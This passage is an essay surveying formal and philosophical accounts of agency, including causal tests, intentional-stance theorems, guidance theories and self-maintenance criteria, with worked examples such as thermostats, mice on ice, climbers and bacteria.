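Biehl and Virgo's second test adds actions and a goal. The state of one of their machines is a single number between 0 and 1. The machine gives output 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. If we interpret the number as the probability that something hidden from the machine is in the first of two positions, it changes with each input exactly as that probability should. The outputs then solve a problem that Edward Sondik worked out in the 1970s. The rewards that define this problem exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

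This approach gives a definite answer for any given machine and task. But we have to know how the machine works inside, and its beliefs must follow probability theory exactly, which no animal's beliefs are likely to do. Biehl and Virgo offer one precise definition and expect that there are others; they don't claim that all agents are rational in this way.

The approach can also apply very broadly. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that anything that keeps itself or its surroundings within some range can be interpreted as having beliefs about those surroundings. For example, if a thermostat's heating is only ever on while the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, we can take "on" to mean that the thermostat believes the room is in that range.

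The theorem covers a doorstop too. A doorstop has only one state, so the only belief we can give it is a fixed one, that things are as they should be. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and witness. They regard the doorstop's model as trivial and think most interesting systems lie between the two, but they don't yet have a way to measure where a system falls in that range. They also say the observer must choose where the system's boundary lies, what the system is trying to do, and how it does it.

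### A task for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that outward behaviour can do little to rule out that a system is an agent. Even an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs can always find a task at which it does as well as possible. If its behaviour is deterministic, there is a task at which it does better than anything that behaves differently.

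The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) constructs the task from the behaviour. For the thermostat, the task would be set in a world that supplies random temperature readings and has a 3/4 chance of granting success at every step. The aim is to succeed at least once. If the device ever does something the thermostat wouldn't do, success becomes impossible from then on. The thermostat is certain to succeed eventually. A device that deviated at the first step would have only one chance and would fail a quarter of the time, and one that first deviated at the second step would have two chances and would fail one time in 16.

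We could construct such a task for the river or, if physics is deterministic, for the chip. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues. If being an agent means behaving in the best way for some task, we can't recognise agents by any special kind of behaviour. McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt that behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

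Random behaviour can also be the best for a task, but some non-random behaviour always does equally well unless the system is limited in what it can do. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits, who wants to leave at the second but can't remember passing any. A driver who always continues never leaves, and one who always turns off leaves at the first exit. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Tossing a coin at every exit is therefore the best a driver without a memory can do, whereas a driver who could remember passing the first exit would succeed every time by turning off at the next.

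McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't yet show which interpretations of a system are better than others. They suspect the answer involves limits of this kind. They also doubt it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes it must do exactly what it does.

The calculation with the triangle supports that doubt. Suppose we replaced the four balloons with 4¹⁰ goals of equal weight, one for every possible series of ten moves. Whatever the triangle did, some goal would fit it, but that goal's weight would be tiny. Adding up the contributions from all the goals gives every path a probability of 4⁻¹⁰, the same as the device description gives to ten moves in new contexts, so the odds would be even. Finding a goal that simply lists the behaviour is therefore no evidence of agency, whereas the red balloon, as a goal, made the same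 path thousands of times more probable.

This answer works well when the behaviour is varied and the goal is short. It doesn't work for the triangle that runs in circles, because "keep going round" is equally short as a rule and as a goal, so the path gives the observer no reason to prefer either.

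## Does agency depend on the causes at work or on how they are described?

An observer can't tell just by watching the triangle circle whether it does so for the sake of something, but might find out by changing the grid. If the triangle circles because it gains something by doing so, it should stop once it no longer gains anything, whereas if it is only following a rule to circle, it will continue.

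In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit, for example, would change it if it learned that its customers had become less willing to pay. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it wouldn't have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. They think the calculation that Orseau and colleagues proposed could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because it is based only on what a system actually does.

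### A mouse on ice

Their main example has three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle one. The mouse sets off left or right, but the floor is icy. It reaches the square it was heading for with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips into the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its chance is therefore

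(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

Heading left gives it a chance of only 0.3.

*Ordinary variables* describe what happens on a single run. Here they are the direction the mouse chooses, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. The direction affects the square, and the square affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how that variable depends on the ordinary variables that affect it. The mechanism for the square is the iciness of the floor, the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese lies on each side, and the mechanism for the direction is the mouse's policy.

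An experimenter who puts the mouse in the left-hand square on one run changes an ordinary variable but not the ice. Resurfacing the floor changes a mechanism, so every later run is different and the mouse has a chance to learn about the change.

Suppose the cheese is now on the right only one time in ten. Heading right succeeds 30 per cent of the time and heading left 70 per cent, so a mouse that has learned this will head left. It will also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four. If both things change, heading right is best again. So the mouse's policy depends on both the slipperiness of the floor and the placing of the cheese. In a diagram, these links run backwards, from what happens after the mouse moves to the policy that governs its move. The mouse learns from earlier runs, so nothing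 has to travel back in time.

To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter checks whether it would still respond to a change in something that had no further effects. In the example, getting the cheese leads to nothing else, so the mouse must want it for its own sake. The squares matter to the mouse only as a means, because it would stop adjusting to the ice if they made no difference to its chance of getting the cheese. The experimenter also checks whether the mouse would stop responding if its own choice had no effects. If someone carried it to a random square whichever way it set off, it would have no reason to keep track of the cheese.

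This second check excludes things that change with their surroundings for no purpose. An iron hinge, for example, rusts and turns more stiffly after a damp winter, but it would rust just as much if nobody ever opened the door.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this procedure finds all the decisions and goals in a system and nothing else. One assumption is that agents learn of every change and respond optimally, which no real mouse does. Another is that only decisions pass the checks, so anyone who suspects that some non-agents also pass has no reason to be persuaded by the proof. MacDermott and colleagues add that somebody has to label the mechanisms by hand, and that the verdict is always yes or no.

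### Prizes, dams and levers

This test changes the world around a system, whereas the test for lookahead changes the system's inner states. If the producers of a game show move the top prize from the middle slot of the pegboard to the far left and leave it there for a thousand drops, the chips will still pile up in the middle. Likewise, if a river valley led to a desert basin instead of the sea, the water at the top would take the same turns. But if an experimenter rewires a cage so that pulling a chain brings pellets and pressing the lever brings nothing, the rat will eventually stop pressing the lever and pull the chain instead.

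Habits also respond to their consequences, given enough time. An overtrained rat presses a lever for food it no longer wants, and a commuter walks to campus without thinking about it, but both would eventually stop if the lever no longer delivered food or the route no longer led to campus. The commuter's walk this morning came from a policy they would have dropped if it had stopped working. That is some reason to call the walk an action, even though the commuter compared no options before setting out.

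Whether a system has changed its policy or met a new situation depends on which variables we count as part of its situation. Suppose a river forks and most of the water goes left, until someone dams the left-hand channel further down. Water backs up to the fork, and from then on the river goes right. It seems to have changed its policy because going left no longer leads anywhere, which makes it harder to dismiss as a mere causal process. We can answer that its policy is still to take the steepest way down, and that the dam has changed only the slope at the fork. But we could say much the same of the rat. Perhaps its policy is still to do whatever has worked best in the trials it remembers, and rewiring the cage has changed only its memories.

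The rat still responds to many more changes than the river does. A dam can affect the fork only by pushing water back to it, so if the dam stands below a waterfall and the pool never reaches the top, the water above will still go left. The rat will give up a lever that yields nothing, something nasty, or something it can get more easily elsewhere. In an essay on agency and causation, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They would measure how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur.

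### Does the maker count?

By this definition, the thermostat that an electrician wired to a cooler is not an agent, because its policy stays the same when its output has the opposite effect. But Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, because its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. They treat most artificial systems that learn by trial and error the same way. Training in a different world would have produced a different policy, but the policy no longer changes once training ends.

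In the comments on *Discovering Agents*, DeepMind's blog post about the paper, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. One of the researchers replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The researcher wanted to distinguish such cases from "proper agents", which are agents in their own right. People would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

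The two verdicts on the thermostat are compatible, since one is about the device and the other is about a larger system that includes its designers. But including designers makes agents very easy to find. The pegboard's designer would have spaced the pegs differently if every chip had won the top prize, so a falling chip and the designer would together be an agent too. It is simpler to say that only the designer is an agent.

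A reflex has no designer, so the larger system here is a line of ancestors, in which those whose reflexes served them badly left fewer descendants. If that lineage is an agent, then something can be an agent without foreseeing anything, and even if no individual animal ever changes its behavior. Falk, who denied that evolution is itself purposeful, would presumably object. If the lineage isn't an agent, then adapting a policy to its results is not sufficient for agency. The term "proper agents" suggests that the lineage isn't one, but the researcher described these thoughts as half-developed.

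### Four choices

Whether to count the makers is one of the choices that make up what Abel and colleagues call a frame. They take four conditions for agency largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt in light of that goal. They argue that applying each condition requires a prior choice, and that this choice is arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

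To illustrate the choice of boundary, Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on what the person is doing with it, the stick may be part of what acts and observes, or part of the surroundings. This choice seems harmless, because moving the boundary changes which system we are asking about. A person and a person with a stick are different systems, as are the thermostat and the thermostat with its designers. Abel and colleagues expect this reply, so they don't rest their case on boundaries alone.

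Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of action with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. We could describe falling as the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, seems to be the source of its own movement. Abel and colleagues argue that Kenton and colleagues' causal test can't settle such cases independently of a frame, because its result depends on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and illustrate it with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, someone makes a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are right or wrong.

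| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three models are reasonable, because people talk about designing a blueprint to get a certain thermometer and about making a thermometer to get correct readings. In all three, somebody was aiming at something.

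A model that leaves out too much can fail to show an agent. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a Mr Jones waters his grass with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still be free to walk round his garden. A larger model that included the garden would show why the smaller one showed no agency. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about their measure of goal-directedness. If we leave out the variable that a system is trying to control, we will find little evidence of a goal, even if the system has one.

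The level of detail in a model can also change how many agents we find. In one kind of learning program, an "actor" chooses actions using the evaluations of a "critic", which aims to predict rewards accurately. A detailed model of this program contains two agents, neither of which aims to get rewards, while a coarser model contains a single agent that does. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that the coarser model is faithful to the detailed one, meaning it correctly predicts the results of the interventions it can describe.

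They also show that such a description can fail. They simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much pollution to allow, changed the citizens' preferences, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. Under a voting system that takes the median vote, this reduced the error by 88.6 per cent compared with predicting that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, it increased the error by 9.3 per cent. So although we can choose to describe a country as an agent, whether the description works depends on how the country makes its decisions.

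Suppose none of the parts behind a piece of behaviour changes its policy in response to anything. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no strictly faithful coarser description can then turn those parts into an agent that does, provided it distinguishes all the inputs that the detailed description distinguishes. This result doesn't determine what counts as a change of policy in the detailed description, which was the difficulty with the dam.

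We seem to have more choice about which goals to attribute to a system. Abel and colleagues suggest that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We could also give anything a goal that counts all results as equally good, so that whatever it did would be best. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude the rock by requiring an agent's policy to differ in at least two circumstances. The rusting hinge would still pass this test, but the check that Kenton and colleagues use would exclude it, because the hinge rusts whether or not its stiffness affects anything. These requirements are choices too, but we have a reason for making them, since a goal that fits whatever happens doesn't help us predict what a system will do when circumstances change.

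Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who held that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the important question is what it adapts to. That seems right, and it makes the dispute over thermostats easier to settle. A thermostat adapts to the temperature but not to the effects of its output, and anyone can confirm both facts. The dispute is only about which kind of adaptation the word "adaptive" should describe. The causal definition is concerned with what the output leads to, so it uses the word for adaptation to those effects.

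### A hierarchy of information processing

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* rejects frame-dependence in a footnote. If agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, the footnote argues, it is a property of a perspective and can no longer be an objective feature of the system. The paper instead proposes to examine how a system transforms the information it receives, and divides systems into three classes:

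- Class I systems have no memory and respond directly to their input, as in a simple reflex.
- Class II systems have an internal state, so past inputs can affect the response, but the rule for responding is fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of what they have done.

In symbols, a Class III system gives the response R to an input I by applying a rule T, and then updates the rule (the paper adds a term for random error):

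R_t = T_t[I_t]

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Here G determines how each response changes the rule for the next one. The paper holds that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. On this account, the commuter's double is not an agent, however sensibly it behaves, because its table never changes. The paper suggests that some people with damage to the visual cortex show Class II processing when they respond to things they aren't conscious of seeing. It notes that they report no sense of agency over these responses, but this is evidence about the feeling of acting, which may be absent even when a person acts.

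A fixed rule with a changing state is harder to tell apart from a changing rule than it might seem. For example, an alarm could sound when the noise in a room goes above 60 decibels, and raise its threshold by one decibel each time it sounds. A noise of 61 decibels would set it off once, but the same noise a minute later would not. The alarm's own response has changed its rule, so by the equations it belongs in Class III. But we could also describe the same circuit, with the same behaviour, as storing a number and always following one rule, which is to sound and add one to the stored number whenever the noise is above it. That description would put the alarm in Class II.

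The paper also has trouble drawing this line. It places thermostats in Class I, even those that adjust their thresholds, yet it lists a simple feedback thermostat as an example of Class II. The "thermostat" in its simulation switches between two settings at regular intervals regardless of its input, so it is more like a timer. The river seems to belong in Class III, because water deepens the channel it flows through and so changes where the next rain will go. Including the river is not a problem if membership in Class III is only a necessary condition for agency. But someone must still decide what counts as the state and what counts as the rule before sorting anything into classes, and Abel and colleagues treat this sort of choice as part of a frame.

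### What velocity shows

Velocity depends on a frame of reference but is still objective, which is a counterexample to the footnote's assumption that nothing frame-dependent can be objective. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both speeds are facts that instruments could measure even if everyone on board were asleep.

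A train has a velocity only relative to something else. If agency is similar, the footnote is right that it is not a property of the system alone, but it doesn't follow that agency depends on the observer's tastes. Once we have specified the system's boundary, the variables and the change we will make, the system either adapts its policy or doesn't, and an observer with different tastes would get the same result.

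The comparison also shows that the theory of frames for agency is incomplete. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another by simple arithmetic, at least at everyday speeds, and whether two trains collide is the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues give no rule for converting verdicts about agency. One researcher in the discussion of DeepMind's post expected that making a model coarser would not change whether it contains any agents, though it could change how many, but had no proof. The theorem about parts that respond to nothing supports part of this expectation.

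Standards for goals and adaptation also resemble the height at which a hill becomes a mountain more than they resemble frames of motion. People can set that height at 300 metres or 600 without disagreeing about how tall any hill is. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that usefulness for prediction or explanation might guide the choice, as it does for Dennett. Someone predicting what will happen when an electrician fits a cooler should draw the boundary around the thermostat and expect a cold room, while someone predicting what the manufacturer will sell next year should include the designers.

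## Must an agent guide its own movements and have goals of its own?

Even if a rat would stop pressing a lever once pressing no longer brought a reward, an experimenter can still push its paw onto the lever. So we can't tell which of a system's movements are its own actions just from knowing that it adapts its policy. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it.

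### The climber

On Davidson's causal theory of action, probably the most widely accepted answer, the right kind of cause makes a movement an action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes he could get one there. Either desire would make sense of the trip. Davidson argued that if Larry went for the haircut and not for the soda, the difference must be that wanting a haircut caused him to go.

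Davidson himself found a case that this theory gets wrong. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he didn't let go on purpose, any more than he would have if a wasp sting had loosened his grip.

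The case is an equal problem for the view that agents look ahead, score their options and choose. Suppose the climber pictures holding on, which may kill both men, and letting go, which would kill one. He scores letting go slightly higher, and his horror at this makes his hands open. He has represented two actions, predicted and scored their results, and the comparison has caused the movement that scored best. The definition of a choice process seems to exclude him, because it requires the comparison to make the system *carry out* the best action. But carrying out an action is doing it, so the definition assumes the difference between doing something and having it happen.

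Adlam and colleagues' further requirement that an agent reliably perform the best action doesn't solve the problem either. Nerves are usually unreliable, but we can imagine a climber so nervous that his hands always open at such a thought, and he still wouldn't be letting go on purpose.

Davidson doubted that anyone could specify the right kind of causation. Alfred Mele later proposed that an intention must cause the movement directly, without a fit of nerves in between. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was letting go on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would do something else if he noticed a safety latch still joining the rope to his hips. The nervous climber's hands would slip in the same way whatever he noticed.

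### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt rejected the causal theory. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it while it happens, not on what came before it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends this idea and quotes Frankfurt's example of a car coasting downhill. The driver is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. Gravity alone moves the car, as it does the chip, but the driver is still guiding it, being ready to intervene and able to do so fairly effectively. If the driver fell asleep, the car might follow the same path with nobody guiding it.

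Di Nucci argues that the climber is a convincing counterexample because he has lost control of his hands. A supporter of the causal theory can accept this and add that the intention must both start the movement and keep guiding it. Di Nucci replies that people can have control without any particular belief or desire causing what they do.

Guidance also explains how a commuter who walks to campus out of habit can count as an agent. The commuter doesn't compare options, but shortens a stride at the kerb, steps round a puddle and is ready to recover from a slip. The commuter is able to deliberate, but only the capacity to guide is in use throughout the walk. An overtrained rat also guides its movement when it presses a lever, if it would press harder on a stiff one. When the experimenter pushes the lever down with the rat's paw, any such adjustment comes from the experimenter.

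Frankfurt thought the same difference exists in much simpler animals. A spider can walk along the ground, or a boy can tie strings to its legs and move them in the same pattern. *Mind and Reality*, a course of philosophy lectures, turns this into an argument with three premises: there is a contrast between what spiders do and what merely happens to them, the same contrast exists in people, and spiders neither have intentions nor deliberate. If all three are true, neither intention nor deliberation can explain the contrast in people.

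*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. *Portia*, a spider that surveys a route from a tower before climbing down to take it, is a good reason not to be sure. But Frankfurt needs only one animal that acts without intentions, so he could use a simpler spider instead. It is easier to doubt that the contrast is the same in spiders and people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the causal theory may describe one central kind of agency and leave room for more basic kinds. In that case, the spider would show that some kinds of agency don't require lookahead, but people could still need it for some of what they do.

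We can't use guidance to explain what an agent is unless we can say which mechanisms count as the agent. Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when an independent mechanism would correct its course if something interfered. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature in this way, and muscles similarly widen a person's pupils as the light fades, but widening one's pupils isn't something one does. Frankfurt therefore has to distinguish guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism that merely belongs to the agent's body. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* raises a similar problem for the causal theory when it asks how movements caused by mere parts of an animal can count as movements by the whole animal. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, also finds the existing versions of Frankfurt's theory problematic.

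In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), the philosopher Tyler Burge describes a kind of agency that doesn't require a mind. He counts behaviour as primitive agency if it serves the organism's functions and the whole organism produces it through its central capacities for behaviour. The widening of a pupil doesn't qualify, because only one subsystem produces it. A paramecium, a single cell that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, is an agent in this sense. Burge doesn't think that it perceives or represents anything, so on his view there were agents before there were representations.

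It is harder to say what makes a capacity "central" in a creature with no nervous system. No single part of a paramecium, not even its nucleus, steers it from moment to moment. There is also a rival explanation for such creatures' useful behaviour. Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, compares a bacterium that swims towards food with a robot lawnmower. If natural selection built the bacterium's steering mechanism, selection may be the real source of its behaviour, as the designer is of the lawnmower's.

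### Meaning that does some work

Fred Dretske offered a way to tell when a system's behaviour has its source in the system and not in its designer. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he considers a thermostat in which a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The strip closes the switch because of its shape, not because that shape indicates the temperature. Similarly, a soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but it would do so even if the word she was singing meant nothing. What the strip's shape means matters only to the designer, who connected the strip to the switch *because* it indicates the temperature.

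In an animal that learns, what a brain state means can affect behavior without anyone understanding that meaning. Suppose a young bird gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly and avoids monarchs afterwards. A state of its brain indicates that a monarch is in front of it. Before the bad meal, this state didn't make the bird turn away. Now it does, and it acquired that role because of what it indicates. Dretske thinks that the bird then has a reason of its own for turning away. He doesn't say the same of a moth that dives by instinct when it hears a bat. Natural selection explains why there are moths with that wiring, but nothing that happened to this moth made it respond to bats that way.

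Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, holds that nothing can be an agent without learning, and illustrates this with a small game-playing program. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step left or right, and the program has to block it by moving the same way. At first the program responds to the arrows at random. Each successful block strengthens the connections that led to it, until the program reliably moves right after the arrow that precedes the attacker's move to the right. If the attacker had used the arrows the other way round, the program would have learned the opposite rule. The designers didn't decide which arrow should lead to which move, and Räz describes this as handing control over to the program.

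Räz accepts that people aren't agents when they are born. That is a serious drawback, because Frankfurt's contrast seems to apply to a newly hatched spider on its first walk as much as to an old one. Learning may be necessary for having reasons of one's own, as Dretske thought, without being necessary for acting. Learning also leaves designers with some control. The program learned how to block the attacker, but its designers decided that blocking counted as success.

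### Something at stake

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde look for goals that nobody else has set. In *Defining Agency* (2009), they propose that an agent must meet three conditions:

- *Individuality.* Its own activity sets it apart from its surroundings, so that an observer doesn't have to draw the boundary.
- *Asymmetry.* It regulates its exchanges with its surroundings more than they do.
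- *Normativity.* It does so according to a norm, and the most basic norm comes from its own need to keep itself going.

An agent needs more than a boundary. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, suggests that a thing is unified when each of its parts makes all the others more probable. For example, we rarely find half a living animal, because the presence of one half makes the other half likely. A soap bubble is unified in this way too, but Biehl doesn't count it as an agent. An agent also needs a norm that its movements can meet or fail to meet. An involuntary tremor comes from within the person, but it can't succeed or fail at anything.

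The conditions give different results for a flame, a thermostat and a bacterium.

| | Candle flame | Thermostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Partly: its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make its wick | No: a factory made its parts and it repairs none of them | Yes: it builds and repairs its own membrane and enzymes |
| Asymmetry | No: fuel and draughts control how it burns | Partly: it switches the heating on and off | Yes: it uses its own energy to swim and adjusts the length of its runs |
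| Norm of its own | No: it does nothing to avoid going out | No: the user chose 20 degrees | Yes, as long as its swimming helps to keep it alive |

The free energy principle had trouble excluding the flame, because a flame returns to its usual states as an organism does. Here the flame fails because it doesn't regulate anything for the sake of its own survival. The thermostat fails because it has nothing at stake. If the room freezes, its owner may be miserable, but the thermostat is no worse off. A bacterium that stops finding food falls apart, whether or not anyone is watching. (Abel and colleagues would add that these verdicts still depend on a frame.)

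Someone could object that natural selection gave the bacterium its taste for sugar much as the user gave the thermostat its setting. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, argues that if a creature's desires come only from its biology or its designer, and only its surroundings can suppress them, the creature is more a "site" of causes than a source of them. She suggests that an intentional agent needs some independence from desires of both kinds. But independence isn't enough. O'Brien imagines a computer that, in a certain state, has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it. The designer doesn't directly determine what the computer does, yet she doubts that the computer itself is in control.

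Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the norm's origin doesn't matter, because the bacterium's need for food is its own if the bacterium itself will die without it. This seems right for simple organisms. It doesn't conflict with O'Brien, whose conditions apply to more sophisticated agents, since a bacterium can have something at stake without being able to resist its own tendencies. Fulda similarly places bacteria between machines and thinkers, since they are too adaptable to be mere automata but can't respond to reasons as open-endedly as thinkers can.

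### Machines and hunger strikers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 2009 account implies that artificial systems can't have even minimal agency, because they have no metabolism. If "metabolism" means the chemistry of living cells, this excludes machines by definition, including a robot that behaved exactly like the commuter, however it worked. But Barandiaran and colleagues write that much is still needed to develop artificial agency, which suggests they see it as unfinished work rather than a contradiction. A machine that built its own parts, and would break down unless it kept finding energy and materials, might then qualify.

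A chess program would still fail, since losing a game does it no harm, and that is a reason to say that winning is its programmers' goal. If an engineer put the program in a body that had to repair itself, without changing how it chose moves, the new machine might have goals of its own, such as finding spare parts. But it is hard to see how winning at chess would become one of them. A patient with a pacemaker presents the opposite problem, because she depends on surgeons to replace the battery but is no less an agent than she was before the pacemaker was fitted.

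Other goals work against survival. Pacific salmon stop eating, struggle upriver to breed, and die. We could explain this by how it continues the lineage, but then the goal no longer comes from the individual's need to maintain itself. A hunger strike is an even harder case, because refusing food is plainly the striker's own action and may kill them.

Even bacteria don't always pursue what is good for them. Desmond cites a review that found only a loose relation between how strongly substances attract bacteria and how much they help them grow. Some attractive substances have little food value, and some nutritious ones attract bacteria only weakly. This may be partly because certain substances are signs of food nearby. Swimming towards them can also serve other ends, such as spreading into new places. In many cases these explanations preserve the link between attraction and survival, but they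 show that we can't infer a bacterium's goals directly from its need for food.

One way to extend the account is to apply it to self-maintaining patterns other than metabolism. Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) modelled habits as patterns of behaviour that last because repeating them strengthens them. This could explain why a smoker keeps smoking. But the goal seems to belong to the habit and to harm the smoker, while the account was meant to explain how the smoker could have goals of their own.

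Frankfurt had suggested a different kind of ownership in 1971. On his account, people identify with a desire when they want to have it and want it to move them. The hunger striker wants the desire for justice to win out over the desire for food, while a reluctant smoker wishes the craving would go away. This account fits both cases much better than survival does. It can't replace the earlier account, though, because it requires desires about desires, which bacteria lack. Having something at stake and endorsing a desire seem to be two ways of having a goal of one's own, and only people and perhaps a few other animals have both.

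### Does a bacterium weigh its options?

Desmond thinks agency appears when an organism has several goals and nothing it has inherited settles which one it should pursue, so merely having a goal is the wrong test, even if the goal is the organism's own. For example, a grazing gazelle sees a lion. It is inclined to stay because it is hungry and to run because it is afraid, but it can't do both. If neither impulse is clearly stronger, the gazelle has to resolve the conflict itself, perhaps by moving a little way off to see whether the lion follows.

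He compares this to what physicists call *symmetry breaking*, in which a system that could equally well go either way goes one way. A rock balanced on a ridge does this when it falls to one side. Desmond answers that an outside force, such as a gust of wind, breaks the symmetry for the rock, whereas the gazelle actively works out which goal to put first.

Desmond's test case is *E. coli*, which has five kinds of receptor for chemicals in its surroundings. Aspartate and several sugars attract it, while the amino acid leucine and some metal ions repel it. The receptors sit in clusters in which the state of one can affect the others, and when their signals conflict the cell may pause. Desmond leaves open whether natural selection has already determined how such a conflict will end or whether the individual cell resolves it.

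The cell is probably not comparing options as the commuter does. Suppose we extend the earlier formula for tumbling so that attractants add to Δ and repellents subtract from it. If rising aspartate adds 0.5 and rising leucine subtracts 0.3, Δ is 0.2 and the cell tumbles at e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent, of its ordinary rate. The cell has weighed one signal against the other, as kitchen scales weigh flour against sugar, but nothing in the sum represents where a different swim would lead.

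This may not trouble Desmond, who holds that deliberation needs no mental representation. But he also distinguishes deliberation from calculation, and thinks the real deliberation is over once someone has assigned values to the goals and adopted a rule for combining them. On this view, the commuter who works out that walking is worth −3 and the bus is worth 0 is only calculating, although Adlam and colleagues take this to be a model case of deliberation. Desmond could say that the commuter deliberated earlier, when deciding how much wet books matter. That is plausible for someone who did decide it, but most people never decide how much they dislike being wet, and they are still making a choice when the answer is easy to work out.

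### Survival that looks ahead

López-Díaz and Gershenson try to combine self-maintenance with looking ahead. They separate four things that people often run together:

- *Autonomy*: the system makes and renews the structures that keep it going, though it takes in matter and energy from outside.
- *Goal-directedness*: it tends to stay in, or return to, conditions in which it can survive.
- *Agency*: something it produces and maintains itself lets it adjust its dealings with its surroundings in the light of what may happen.
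- *Open-endedness*: it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

The thermostat lacks the first of these, and so does a virus on its own, because the virus relies on a host to renew the structures it needs. A simple self-maintaining chemical system might be autonomous without being an agent, if it recovered from disturbances but did nothing about them beforehand. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't exclude machines in principle, since on their account agency depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of.

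On this account, lookahead is not enough for agency. The thermostat that predicts the results of heating and not heating is not an agent, because an engineer supplied its predictor and someone else has to repair it. The chess program is not an agent for the same reason. This answers the objection that a tiny change turns a thermostat into a chooser, because the change adds a prediction but does not give the device a stake in the outcome.

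However, they use "anticipation" to mean something weaker than lookahead. They describe it as the use of present states and traces of the past to influence what happens next, not as clairvoyance or "a separately installed predictor". A bacterium that swims towards aspartate because aspartate is usually a sign of food may be anticipating in this sense without representing any future meal. An organism could therefore be an agent on their account without meeting the conditions that Adlam and colleagues set.

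They propose to measure anticipation by how much an inner state I helps an observer to predict an action A:

gain = L(A | S, E, H, V) − L(A | S, E, H, V, I)

L is the average error of the predictions. S is what the system senses, E is the state of its surroundings, H is its relevant history and V is how well it is surviving. Suppose that an observer who knows all four gives the commuter's actual choice a probability of 0.6 each morning, and that also knowing whether the commuter expects rain raises this to 0.9. If we measure error by the negative natural logarithm of the probability, it falls from 0.51 to 0.11, a gain of about 0.4.

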